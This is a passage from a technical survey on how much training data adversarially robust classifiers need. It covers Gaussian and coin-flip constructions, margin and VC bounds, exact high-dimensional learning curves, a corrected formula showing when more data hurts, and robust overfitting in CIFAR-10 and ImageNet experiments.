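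Schmidt and colleagues tried this on real images by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed channels, $\max(0,\,x-\varepsilon)$ and $\max(0,\,x-(1-\varepsilon))$, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A black pixel still gives zero in both channels after an adversary raises it by up to $\varepsilon$. White pixels still vary a little, so the layer only approximates rounding. Networks with this layer needed far fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the layer gave nearly the best robustness known at the time with no other change to the architecture or the training.

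The original network could have learned such filters itself, and Mądry and colleagues had found that adversarially trained MNIST networks do. Building the filters in saves the data needed to learn them. The test may overstate the gain, because it used 20 steps of PGD, which gets no gradient from a pixel where both channels are flat.

On CIFAR-10, the same layer made no significant difference. The dataset's pixel values are spread over the whole range, so no threshold separates signal from perturbation.

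Two-valued data also doesn't guarantee that robust learning needs little extra data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs data on which rounding works perfectly but robust learning is still infeasible. The first $d-1$ coordinates are independent fair coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is a function of them, chosen at random from all possible functions. The last coordinate equals the label times a tiny number $s$.

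A classifier that reads only the last coordinate is always right and needs no training data. An adversary with budget $s$ can set that coordinate to zero, leaving only the coin flips to classify from. Rounding undoes the adversary's changes to the coin flips, so a perfectly robust classifier exists, but the learner can find it only by seeing the label of nearly every combination of flips. With 1,000 training examples, the construction uses $d=17$, which gives $2^{16}=65{,}536$ combinations. The training set covers at most 1.5% of them, and any learner can only guess on the rest, so its average robust error is at least 49.2%. The number of examples needed for robust classification grows exponentially with $d$.

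In the Bernoulli model, the coordinates that make it possible to learn an accurate classifier from few examples remain informative after the attack. Prach and Lampert instead put all the easily learned information in a coordinate that the adversary can erase.

### Classes with a gap between them

Robust classifiers may also need extra data because the classes overlap. The Gaussian classes overlap, and the adversary pushes them closer together. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) asked how much more data robust learning needs when some linear classifier has zero robust error, so that perfect accuracy and perfect robustness are both possible.

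Standard accuracy is easy to achieve on such data if the gap between the classes is reasonably wide. The maximum-margin classifier chooses the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest training points. By a classical result, its expected standard error is of order $(\text{diameter}/\text{margin})^2/n$, where both lengths are Euclidean, and does not depend on the dimension $d$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that robustness can be much harder. For any cap above 20 on the ratio of diameter to margin, every learning algorithm, and every $n$, some distribution within the cap forces an expected robust error of order $d/n$. This holds for every $\ell_p$ budget with $p>1$, including $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$.

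Their explanation is geometric. Suppose the positive class lies at $x_1\ge0.1$ and the negative class at $x_1\le-0.1$, the remaining coordinates form a vector of length at most 1, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. The plane $x_1=0$ is the only one with zero robust error. The tilted plane $x_1=0.05\,x_2$ stays in the gap between the classes, so it has zero standard error. But the positive point with $x_1=0.12$ and $x_2=1$ is only 0.07 from the tilted plane, so the adversary can push it across.

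Any plane that stays inside the gap between the classes is accurate, but a robust learner has to find one exact plane, and only examples near the inner edges of the classes help locate it. In $d$ dimensions a plane can tilt in $d-1$ independent directions and also shift, so there are $d$ quantities to estimate. Roughly, $n$ examples leave an error of order $1/n$ in each, for a total error of order $d/n$.

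The difficulty comes from the budget using up the whole gap. Suppose that even after the worst allowed perturbation of every input, the two classes remain at least a distance $\gamma$ from some hyperplane. Bhattacharjee and colleagues combine adversarial training with the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms:

1. Start with $w=0$ and take the training examples one at a time.
2. Find the allowed perturbation $z$ of the current input with the lowest margin $y\langle w,z\rangle$.
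3. If that margin is zero or negative, add $yz$ to $w$. Otherwise leave $w$ alone.

Its guarantee follows from the usual perceptron argument, applied to perturbed points. Let $u$ be the unit vector perpendicular to the robust hyperplane, which passes through the origin, and let no perturbed input be longer than $\Delta$, the diameter of the perturbed data. Each update raises $\langle w,u\rangle$ by at least $\gamma$. It raises $\|w\|_2^2$ by at most $\Delta^2$, because $w$ had a margin of at most zero on the point it just added. After $k$ updates,

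$$k\gamma\;\le\;\langle w,u\rangle\;\le\;\|w\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt k\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k\le\frac{\Delta^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

With $\Delta=10$ and $\gamma=0.5$, at most 400 examples ever cause an update, however many the learner sees. The chance that a fresh input would cause an update is therefore of order $\Delta^2/(\gamma^2n)$, which bounds the expected robust error. The dimension does not appear in this bound, but it can affect the lengths. An ℓ∞ perturbation has Euclidean length up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so an ℓ∞ adversary can make $\Delta$ much larger when $d$ is large. The hard distributions have $\gamma=0$, where the bound is infinite.

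### Are image classes separated enough?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart classes lie in four image datasets. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the largest difference in any pixel value as the distance. These distances have to exceed $2\varepsilon$ for a robust classifier to exist.

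| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

(Restricted ImageNet is a subset of the classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For it and SVHN, the figures leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.)

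At the perturbation budgets researchers use, the classes are more than far enough apart to avoid overlapping. Yang and colleagues proved that, with such separation, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is both robust and accurate. If the full distributions are separated like the samples, this classifier is correct on every input under every allowed perturbation.

The distances Yang and colleagues measured between individual images do not show that image data belong to the easy case, because the bound with $\gamma$ in it needs a hyperplane between the classes. Two classes can be far apart by their measure and still wind around each other so that no hyperplane separates them, and linear classifiers on raw pixels perform poorly on CIFAR-10. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend their bound to kernel classifiers, which draw a hyperplane after a fixed nonlinear transformation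 of the input, but the margin is then measured in the transformed space.

The nearest-class classifier is defined using every possible image of each class, but a learner has only the training set. Prach and Lampert showed that the simplest substitute, the label of the nearest training image, becomes robust with enough data. If some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size $b$ on inputs in $[0,1]^d$, then $37\lceil1/b\rceil^d$ examples bring nearest-neighbour accuracy to 99% under perturbations of size $b/2$. Half of CIFAR-10's training distance is 0.106, and setting $b$ to that value gives $37\times10^{3072}$ images. This is an upper bound, and images have a lot of structure that would reduce it, but separation alone cannot. In Prach and Lampert's coin-flip data, any two inputs with different labels differ by 2 in some coordinate, and robust learning still takes exponentially many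 examples.

Prach and Lampert also looked for the equivalent of the tiny last coordinate in CIFAR-10. They found linear subspaces that contain only a small fraction of the variation between images, too little for a robust classifier to use. Ordinary networks trained on images projected into those subspaces still reached high standard accuracy. Like the coin-flip data, CIFAR-10 therefore contains some easily learned information that an adversary can erase. The projections do not show how hard the remaining information is to learn.

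### The worst case over all distributions

For linear classifiers, robust error of order $d/n$ is close to the worst case. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal showed in 2018 that robust linear classification has VC dimension $d+1$, the same as ordinary linear classification. For classifiers in general, the best known bound on robust sample complexity remained exponential in the VC dimension $V$ until 2026.

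In August 2026, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* removed the exponential by proving a $V/\alpha$ bound for the realizable case, where some classifier in the class has zero robust error. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same bound and also covered the case where no classifier in the class has zero robust error. In that case, on the order of $V/\alpha^2$ examples bring robust error within $\alpha$ of the best in the class, again as in ordinary learning. Montasser's bound for this case has additional logarithmic factors.

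Montasser's learner takes a majority vote, as Hanneke and Shaeiri's does, but uses bagging, which trains each classifier on examples drawn from the data with replacement. Voting works because some perturbation of almost every test input may fool a single robustly trained classifier, but different perturbations fool different classifiers. To fool the majority vote, the adversary needs one perturbation that fools half the classifiers. Montasser proved that, on average over test inputs, the most effective perturbation fools only a fraction of order $V/n$ of the classifiers, up to logarithmic factors.

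In their short proof for the realizable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out each of $m$ examples in turn and predict it by a vote of the classifiers trained on all subsets of the others. They suppose the adversary defeats the vote on $q$ of the $m$ examples, and choose one successful perturbation for each.

- The vote fails on a left-out example only if at least half the subsets without it give classifiers that mislabel its perturbation. Half of all subsets omit any given example, so at least a quarter of all subsets mislabel each of the $q$ perturbations. Counting then shows that at least one subset in 16 mislabels $q/5$ or more of them.
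- A classifier never mislabels the perturbation of an example it trained on, because it has zero robust training error. A subset that mislabels a particular set of $q/5$ perturbations must therefore omit all of those examples, and only a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets do.
- The VC dimension limits the number of different error patterns to about $(eq/V)^V$ when $q$ is larger than $V$.

Together these give $\tfrac1{16}\le(eq/V)^V\,2^{-q/5}$. For large $q$, the exponential factor decays faster than the polynomial factor grows, so $q$ is at most $60V$. Therefore, at most $60V$ of the $m$ left-out predictions fail, a fraction of order $V/m$, for any distribution and any perturbations.

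Voting lets the learner use classifiers outside the original class, but it takes more computation. Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner that can only call a robust training procedure must call it up to $2^{V+1}-1$ times. With fewer calls, its robust error can exceed 20% at least a third of the time, regardless of how much data it has. Ordinary learning needs only three calls to an ordinary training procedure. Linear classifiers avoid this extra computation too, since the number of calls Montasser's method needs for them grows only in proportion to $d$.

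Even so, the gaps on particular distributions remain. The table shows how many examples are needed for a small fixed error, up to constant factors. The last column gives the worst-case bound for a class that contains a robust classifier.

| Data | Standard error | Robust error | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model, fixed budget | 1 | $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithm | $d$ |
| Bernoulli model, rounding then a linear rule | 1 | 1 | $d$ |
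| Linear gap that the budget uses up | independent of $d$ | $d$ | $d$ |
| Coin flips with a faint last coordinate | none | $2^{d-1}$ | $2^{d-1}$ |

In every row, the number of examples needed for robustness stays within the worst-case bound. The gaps between robustness and accuracy appear where accuracy needs far fewer examples than that bound. In the worked Gaussian example with $d=10^8$, the bound for 1% error is of order ten billion examples for both, but accuracy actually needed 1 example and robustness a few hundred.

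The bound is also of little use for large networks on CIFAR-10. A network that can fit every possible labelling of the 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that sample size.

### Resisting most perturbations

So far, an input has counted as an error if any allowed perturbation makes the classifier mislabel it. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed a weaker requirement in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. Under their definition, an input counts as an error only if the classifier mislabels it for more than a chosen fraction $\rho$ of perturbations drawn at random, usually uniformly, from the allowed set.

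This is a large change in high dimensions, because a random perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 is almost perpendicular to any given linear classifier's weights. With $d=3072$, 99% of such perturbations move the input towards the decision boundary by less than 0.021, while the worst one moves it by the full 0.5. Robey and colleagues proved that for two Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 budget, the best achievable error under the relaxed requirement exceeds the best standard error by only order $1/\sqrt d$, for any fixed $\rho>0$. At $\rho=0$ the difference does not vanish as $d$ grows.

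The extra data requirement can also vanish when perturbations are random rather than adversarial. In the worked Gaussian example, a classifier trained on one example has a mean margin of about $10^8$ on a fresh input, with a standard deviation of about $4\times10^7$. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 reduces the margin by $2.5\times10^9$, while a random perturbation of the same maximum size typically changes it by only about $2\times10^5$. One training example is therefore enough to resist 99% of random perturbations on all but about 0.6% of inputs, whereas averaging needs 830 examples to reach 1% robust error.

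Robey and colleagues' theorem on sample complexity is narrower. For any threshold $\rho_0$ below one half, they construct a class of classifiers that takes on the order of $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ examples to learn at $\rho=0$, but a constant number, matching ordinary learning, when $\rho$ lies between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$. But the class depends on $\rho_0$, and the logarithm grows slowly, so a threshold of one in a million gives about 20. The theorem shows that the relaxation can restore the standard sample complexity, but not how often it does.

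Their 2022 CIFAR-10 experiments show how much robustness the weaker requirement gives up. They trained a network for the relaxed objective and tested it on 100 random perturbations of each test image, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network classified at least 99% of the perturbations correctly on 88.6% of images, compared with 82.3% for an adversarially trained network. Its standard accuracy was also higher, at 93.8% against 84.4%. But its accuracy against PGD was only 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for the adversarially trained network. A network with no robust training already met the 99% requirement on 79.2% of images. Random perturbations are a reasonable model of noise, but an adversary who can compute gradients can easily find the rare perturbations that cause errors.

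## Exact learning curves in high dimensions, and when more data hurts

A bound of order $\sqrt d$ is too coarse to determine whether robust error at a given sample size is 5% or 25%, or whether the learning curve has a bump. The worked Gaussian example gave actual percentages because the sample-mean classifier has an explicit formula. Adversarial training with the usual losses has no such formula, because its weights solve an optimization problem that involves every training example at once. Since about 2020, several groups have still computed its error exactly for linear classifiers by working in a limit known as the proportional regime.

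### The proportional regime

In this limit, the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow to infinity with $n/d$ fixed. The data are again two Gaussian classes with means $\pm\mu$ and, in the simplest case, noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The length $\|\mu\|_2$ stays constant as $d$ grows, so a typical coordinate of $\mu$ has size about $1/\sqrt d$, and an ℓ∞ budget must shrink at the same rate.

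When $n/d$ is fixed, for example at three examples per dimension, the learner has a fixed amount of information about each weight. The direction it learns therefore makes an angle with $\mu$ strictly between 0 and 90 degrees. The angle varies from one training set to the next, but this variation vanishes as $d$ grows, so each $n/d$ gives a single angle. Plotting error against $n/d$ then gives a curve with no unknown constants. These exact curves cover the range between Schmidt and colleagues' $\sqrt d$ theorem, where $n/d$ is near zero and the signal strengthens as $d$ grows, and Dan and colleagues' rates, where $n/d$ tends to infinity.

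Only a few features of the weight vector $w$ affect its error. Split $w$ into a part of length $a$ along $\mu$ and a perpendicular part of length $b$, which holds whatever the classifier has picked up from noise. With $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and an ℓ∞ budget $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{standard accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2\,a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\right),\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2\,a-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\right).$$

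For an ℓ2 budget, $\|w\|_2$ replaces $\|w\|_1$. If $\|\mu\|_2=2$, the ℓ2 budget is 0.5 and $a=b=1$, standard accuracy is 92.1% and robust accuracy is 82.0%. If more data halves $b$, they rise to 96.3% and 90.1%. Both accuracies depend only on the angle between $w$ and $\mu$, so for a given budget they rise and fall together. Under an ℓ∞ budget they need not, because two vectors at the same angle to $\mu$ can have very different $\|w\|_1$.

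### From a random matrix to a few numbers

The remaining unknowns are $a$, $b$ and $\|w\|_1$ for the classifier that adversarial training produces. The main tool for finding them is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which extends an inequality that Gordon published in 1988. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) applies the theorem roughly as follows.

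1. With a linear classifier's worst-case margin put into the loss, adversarial training minimizes the average of $\ell\big(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$ over $w$, where $\ell$ is a decreasing convex loss such as the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-t)$.
2. Give the margin of each example its own variable $v_i$, and add a multiplier $u_i$ that penalizes any mismatch between $v_i$ and $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle$. Training is now a minimum over $w$ and $v$ and a maximum over $u$. The $n\times d$ matrix of noise, $Z$, appears in only one term, $u^{\mathsf T}Zw$.
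3. Replace that term by $\|w\|_2\,\langle g,u\rangle+\|u\|_2\,\langle h,w\rangle$, where $g$ and $h$ are independent normal vectors with $n$ and $d$ entries. The two expressions are not equal for a particular $u$ and $w$. The theorem guarantees something weaker: because the problem is convex in $w$ and $v$ and concave in $u$, the old and new problems have the same optimal value in the limit, and their solutions have the same $a$, $b$ and $\|w\|_1$.
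4. Hold those three numbers fixed and optimize over everything else. The vectors $g$ and $h$ then enter only through averages over many entries, and each average converges to an expectation.
5. Solve what is left, a min-max problem in about eight ordinary numbers, on a computer. Put the resulting $a$, $b$ and $\|w\|_1$ into the accuracy formulas.

The component of the noise along $\mu$ must be handled separately in step 3. In ordinary classification one can rotate the data so that $\mu$ lies along the first axis, but with an ℓ∞ adversary the direction of $\mu$ matters because rotation changes $\|w\|_1$.

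The limit approximates problems of modest size well. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi trained classifiers by gradient descent with $d=400$ and averaged 100 runs per setting. The results fell almost exactly on the predicted curves.

### What the curves show for linear classifiers

Each curve has a threshold value of $n/d$ below which some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed perturbation, with probability tending to 1, and above which none does. A stronger adversary lowers this threshold. For class centres of length 1, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's formula gives a threshold of about 3.7 examples per dimension with no adversary and 1.5 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

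Below the threshold, gradient descent on the adversarial loss converges in direction to the classifier with the largest worst-case margin. Under an ℓ2 budget this is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, because the adversary reduces every example's distance to the boundary by $\varepsilon$, whatever the boundary's direction. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget therefore doesn't change standard accuracy below the threshold, but it raises it above the threshold. Under an ℓ∞ budget, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy below the threshold. Above the threshold, increasing the ℓ∞ budget first raises standard accuracy and then lowers it, and the turning point depends on $n/d$.

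With both norms, standard accuracy in these experiments rose with $n/d$ over the whole range, although at different rates on the two sides of the threshold. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, found that standard and robust error both fell steadily as $n/d$ grew, with a second sharp drop just after the threshold. They used the hinge loss, an ℓ∞ budget and a very small penalty on the size of the weights. Robust error approached the lowest value any classifier can reach. No combination of training and test budgets produced double descent, the pattern in which error falls, rises and falls again. Linear regression under attack does show that pattern, so its absence here depends on the task and the loss.

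Taheri and colleagues also varied the training budget while holding the test budget fixed. The best training budget was usually larger than the test budget, and it grew as data became scarcer. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy at moderate sample sizes and reduced it at very large ones. When examples are few, the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ suppresses weights that the learner has fitted to noise, which helps on clean inputs too. With plenty of data, the learner fits little noise, so the penalty mostly distorts the weights.

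### Models with more parameters than data

A linear classifier has as many weights as the input has dimensions, so its learning curves do not show the effect of model size separately from the difficulty of the data. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) separate the two with a random features model, a two-layer network with $N$ hidden units in which the first-layer weights are random and fixed and only the second layer is trained. The task is regression with standard normal inputs and $y=\langle x,\beta\rangle$ plus noise, where $\|\beta\|_2=1$. The attack has an ℓ2 budget, and they measure squared error on the attacked inputs. $N$, $n$ and $d$ all grow in proportion.

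Without an adversary, the error shows double descent as the network's width $N$ grows, and it is lowest for an infinitely wide network. With three examples per dimension, noiseless labels and an adversarial budget of up to 0.5, robust error is lowest at a finite width somewhat above the number of training examples $n$, and widening the network further raises the error. With a budget of 0.1 and 100 or more examples per dimension, robust error can rise with $N$ from the start.

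At budgets of 1 or more, the adversarially trained model, whatever its width, does worse than a model that always answers zero. A budget of 1 is severe here because it lets an attacker change the output of the true function $\langle x,\beta\rangle$ by 1, the standard deviation of the noiseless label. Even without label noise, the true function therefore has a robust squared error of 1, no better than always answering zero.

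Hassani and Javanmard interpret their results as consistent with evidence that more data helps robustness, since more data means fewer parameters per example. That is plausible, but their curves vary $N$ at a fixed $n/d$, and training a given network on more examples changes $n/d$ as well.

### Three adversary regimes, and an error in the formula

The claim that more data can hurt comes mainly from a simpler problem. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study Gaussian classes with the linear loss $-y\langle w,x\rangle$ and an ℓ∞ budget, and keep every weight between $-W$ and $W$. They measure the expected loss of the adversarially trained classifier on unperturbed inputs. Their theorem describes three regimes:

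- With a weak adversary, whose budget is well below every coordinate of $\mu$, each additional example lowers the loss.
- With a medium adversary, whose budget is just below those coordinates, the loss falls, rises and falls again. The rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as the budget approaches the signal.
- With a strong adversary, whose budget is at least as large as every coordinate, the loss eventually rises with every example.

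The linear loss lets one check this by hand, because the training problem splits into separate problems for each coordinate. Let $\bar u$ be the average of $y_ix_i$ in one coordinate. Adversarial training chooses $w$ to maximize

$$\bar u\,w-\varepsilon|w|\qquad\text{subject to } |w|\le W.$$

If $|\bar u|>\varepsilon$, the best choice is the largest weight with the sign of $\bar u$. If $|\bar u|<\varepsilon$, the second term outweighs the first for every nonzero $w$, so the best choice is $w=0$. The published solution is $W\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar u-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar u))$. This is correct in the first case, but in the second it gives a weight of magnitude $W$ with the wrong sign, which scores $-W(|\bar u|+\varepsilon)$, whereas $w=0$ scores zero. The mistake comes from a lemma in a companion paper, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020). The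 lemma's proof shows that $w$ must have the same sign as $\bar u$ but drops this condition before the final maximization.

With the correct solution, and with $\mu$ now standing for the mean in this one coordinate, $\bar u$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$. The expected standard loss is

$$L_n=-\mu W\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu-\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu+\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)-1\right].$$

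If $\varepsilon\le\mu$, the first term in $\Phi$ never falls as $n$ grows and the second always rises, so the loss falls with every example. The medium regime disappears. If $\varepsilon>\mu$, the first term shrinks towards zero, and the loss falls briefly before rising towards zero. The table uses the values from Min and colleagues' illustration, $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=2$, with $W=1$. A lower loss is better, and the best possible is $-1$.

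| Examples | ε = 0.9, published formula | ε = 0.9, corrected | ε = 1.5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −0.34 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| 16 | −0.20 | −0.58 | −0.16 |
| 100 | −0.38 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| 400 | −0.68 | −0.84 | 0.00 |
| 1,600 | −0.95 | −0.98 | 0.00 |

The result for the strong regime still holds after the correction, but it looks less paradoxical. When the budget exceeds the signal, the best robust rule of Bhagoji and colleagues ignores the coordinate, and adversarial training does the same with enough data. With few examples, noise often pushes $\bar u$ above $\varepsilon$, so the learner uses the coordinate by mistake and gains some accuracy on clean inputs. More data corrects the mistake and so removes that gain.

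The expected loss under attack, by contrast, falls with $n$ for every budget, so more data hurts only the performance that adversarial training does not optimize. At $\varepsilon=1.5$, the expected loss under attack drops from 0.46 with one example to 0.08 with 16.

### Does the reversal need a linear loss?

Min and colleagues give a second example with ordinary classification error, the Manhattan model. Each of $N$ locations along a line has a positive point at height $\mu$ and a negative point at height $-\mu$. The classifier is a step function that labels everything above it positive. Training selects the function closest to zero among those with the fewest robust errors on the training set. They prove that standard error is zero at every sample size if $\varepsilon<2\mu$. If $\varepsilon$ lies between $2\mu$ and one half, standard error rises with every additional example.

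To protect a positive training point, the step function has to drop to $\mu-\varepsilon$ at that location. When $\varepsilon>2\mu$, that value is below $-\mu$, so the classifier mislabels the negative point there. At a location with no training example, the function stays at zero, which classifies both points correctly. With ten locations, the expected standard error is 5% after one example and 33% after ten, and it approaches 50% as more examples are added.

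Robust error, by contrast, falls as examples are added, from 95% after one example to 67% after ten, and tends to 50%. At a location without examples, the adversary can push both points across the step function, so both count as robust errors. An example at that location makes one of the two points safe. No classifier can get robust error below 50%, because the adversary can move the two points at a location to the same place.

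Min and colleagues' simulations do not use the faulty formula, and in some of them more data hurts standard performance even at budgets smaller than the signal. In one, a threshold separates two overlapping one-dimensional classes with $\mu=\sigma=1$, and training minimizes classification error under attack. For budgets between 0.7 and 1.0, standard error rises over some range of training set sizes and then falls. For budgets above 1, it keeps rising. At those budgets the best possible robust error is one half, which a classifier can achieve by giving every input the same label. In another simulation, a support vector machine (a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss) separates two-dimensional classes with mean $(1,1)$ and unit noise. Its standard test loss falls with more data at a budget of 0.5 but rises at 0.7.

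The effect therefore requires neither a linear loss nor a budget larger than the signal. But in all these examples the adversary removes at least half of the signal in each coordinate, and the error that rises is always the standard one. Taheri and colleagues also used the hinge loss but saw no rise. Their simulations had 200 dimensions instead of two, and the largest budgets they report for the test adversary were just below the typical size of a coordinate of the mean.

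### When the difference from a standard model widens

Chen and colleagues study how the difference in standard loss between an adversarially trained classifier and a normally trained one changes with $n$ in the same Gaussian problem. They prove that the adversarially trained classifier's loss is never lower. If the budget is below the signal, the difference grows at first and then shrinks to zero. If the budget is above the signal, the difference keeps growing with $n$ towards a positive limit.

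The corrected solution halves the difference at every $n$ and leaves its shape unchanged, so these conclusions still hold. With $\mu=1$, $\sigma=2$, $W=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.9$, the difference is 0.03 with one example, 0.39 with 25, 0.31 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,600. Both classifiers improve while the difference grows. Normal training needs only enough examples to determine the sign of $\bar u$, which is few. Adversarial training also needs enough to establish that $\bar u$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, which takes hundreds when $\mu$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ by only 0.1. A widening difference can therefore reflect slower learning rather than harm.

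Chen and colleagues also simulated linear regression with one normally distributed input. The squared error of robust regression minus that of ordinary regression rose with more data, even at a budget of 0.05. This difference started at a huge negative value because ordinary least squares can give wildly wrong slopes with one or two examples, and the robust penalty prevents this. As data accumulate, ordinary regression converges to the true slope, while robust regression converges to a smaller one and keeps a permanent error on clean inputs.

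### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With few training examples, adversarial training can make a classifier less robust than normal training would. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang proved this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) for a high-dimensional linear problem in which a perfectly robust classifier exists. In the cases discussed so far, adversarial training at worst trades standard accuracy for robustness.

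A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate equals $5y$, another 10,000 coordinates are standard normal noise, and the adversary can change only the first coordinate, by up to 3. A classifier that reads only the first coordinate is always right, even under attack. But with 100 training examples, the noise coordinates alone can separate the training set with a margin of about $\sqrt{10{,}000/100}=10$. The maximum-margin classifier weights signal and noise in proportion to the margin each provides, so the ratio is 5 to 10 in normal training. In adversarial training, the attack reduces the signal's margin to $5-3=2$, so the ratio becomes 2 to 10.

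| Training | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.6% | 16% |
| Adversarial | 16% | 34% |

Adversarial training makes the classifier rely more on noise than standard training does, because the noise seems more reliable during training. With enough examples, the noise can no longer separate the training set, and both standard and adversarial training approach the correct classifier.

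This seems to contradict Taheri and colleagues' finding that scarce data calls for a larger training budget, but the adversaries differ in what they can perturb. Training against an ℓ∞ adversary penalizes weight on noise, because that adversary perturbs noise coordinates as well as signal. The adversary in the calculation above attacks only the signal, so training against it penalizes weight on the signal.

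### Evidence from neural networks

Clarysse and colleagues also saw adversarial training reduce robust accuracy in small-sample experiments on image datasets. The attacks were visible and removed information about the class, for example by masking part of the image. The result fits the calculation, but such attacks are quite unlike the faint pixel changes that an 8/255 budget allows.

The evidence that more data can hurt an adversarially trained network is weaker. Min and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested only linear models and one-dimensional thresholds. The closest result for networks comes from experiments by Tsipras and colleagues in 2018, on MNIST among other datasets, which Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi cite, as do Taheri and colleagues. With very few training images, adversarially trained networks had higher standard accuracy than normally trained ones, but with more images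 they were less accurate than normally trained ones. The two learning curves cross, much as in the linear theory, but they could cross even if both kept rising.

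## The gap between robust training and test accuracy in neural networks

Evidence about the robust error of deep networks on real images has to come from training runs, because no formula gives that error. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues began with two adversarially trained networks. One, a wide residual network (a deep image classifier with many channels per layer), had 47% robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best published figure at the time. The other, trained on MNIST, reached about 90% robust accuracy on test images and only slightly more on training images.

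The CIFAR-10 network's standard test accuracy was about 87%. (The paper prints 87% as the error, an obvious slip.) The network withstood attacks on nearly all its training images, so it must also have classified those images correctly when they were unmodified. The gap between its training and test accuracy was therefore about 13 points without an attack and about 50 points with one.

### Training on subsets of the data

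To measure how accuracy depends on the amount of data, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVHN was the most useful because its additional images bring the total to more than 600,000. Every subset had equal class proportions and contained all the smaller subsets. For each subset size and test budget, they trained networks with several training budgets, attacked them with 20 steps of PGD, and kept the best result so that the curves would depend less on any one model. On SVHN they also tried a larger network.

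On all three datasets, networks needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than the same standard accuracy. This is weak evidence for a sample-complexity gap, because the highest achievable accuracy may be lower for robust classification than for standard classification.

The SVHN curves avoid this problem because each one can be compared with its own maximum. Standard accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. CIFAR-10 has too few images for the same comparison. The SVHN result still depends on the networks and training methods of 2018, and a better method might need fewer images. These experiments also predate the discovery that adversarial training can lower robust test accuracy if it goes on too long, so some of the robust accuracies may be too low.

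### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and recorded test accuracy throughout training. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust training accuracy kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. Normally trained networks, by contrast, can usually fit their training set completely without losing test accuracy.

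The same decline appeared on every dataset they tried. The table converts their error rates to accuracies. "Best" is the epoch with the highest robust test accuracy, and "final" is the average of the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy: best / final | Standard accuracy: best / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% / 54.4% | 89.8% / 90.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% / 73.6% | 92.8% / 93.0% |
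| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% / 48.6% | 86.1% / 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% / 68.9% | 88.7% / 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% / 21.4% | 52.7% / 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% / 37.5% | 62.5% / 60.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% / 14.5% | 63.0% / 49.5% |

(CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10, in a hundred classes.)

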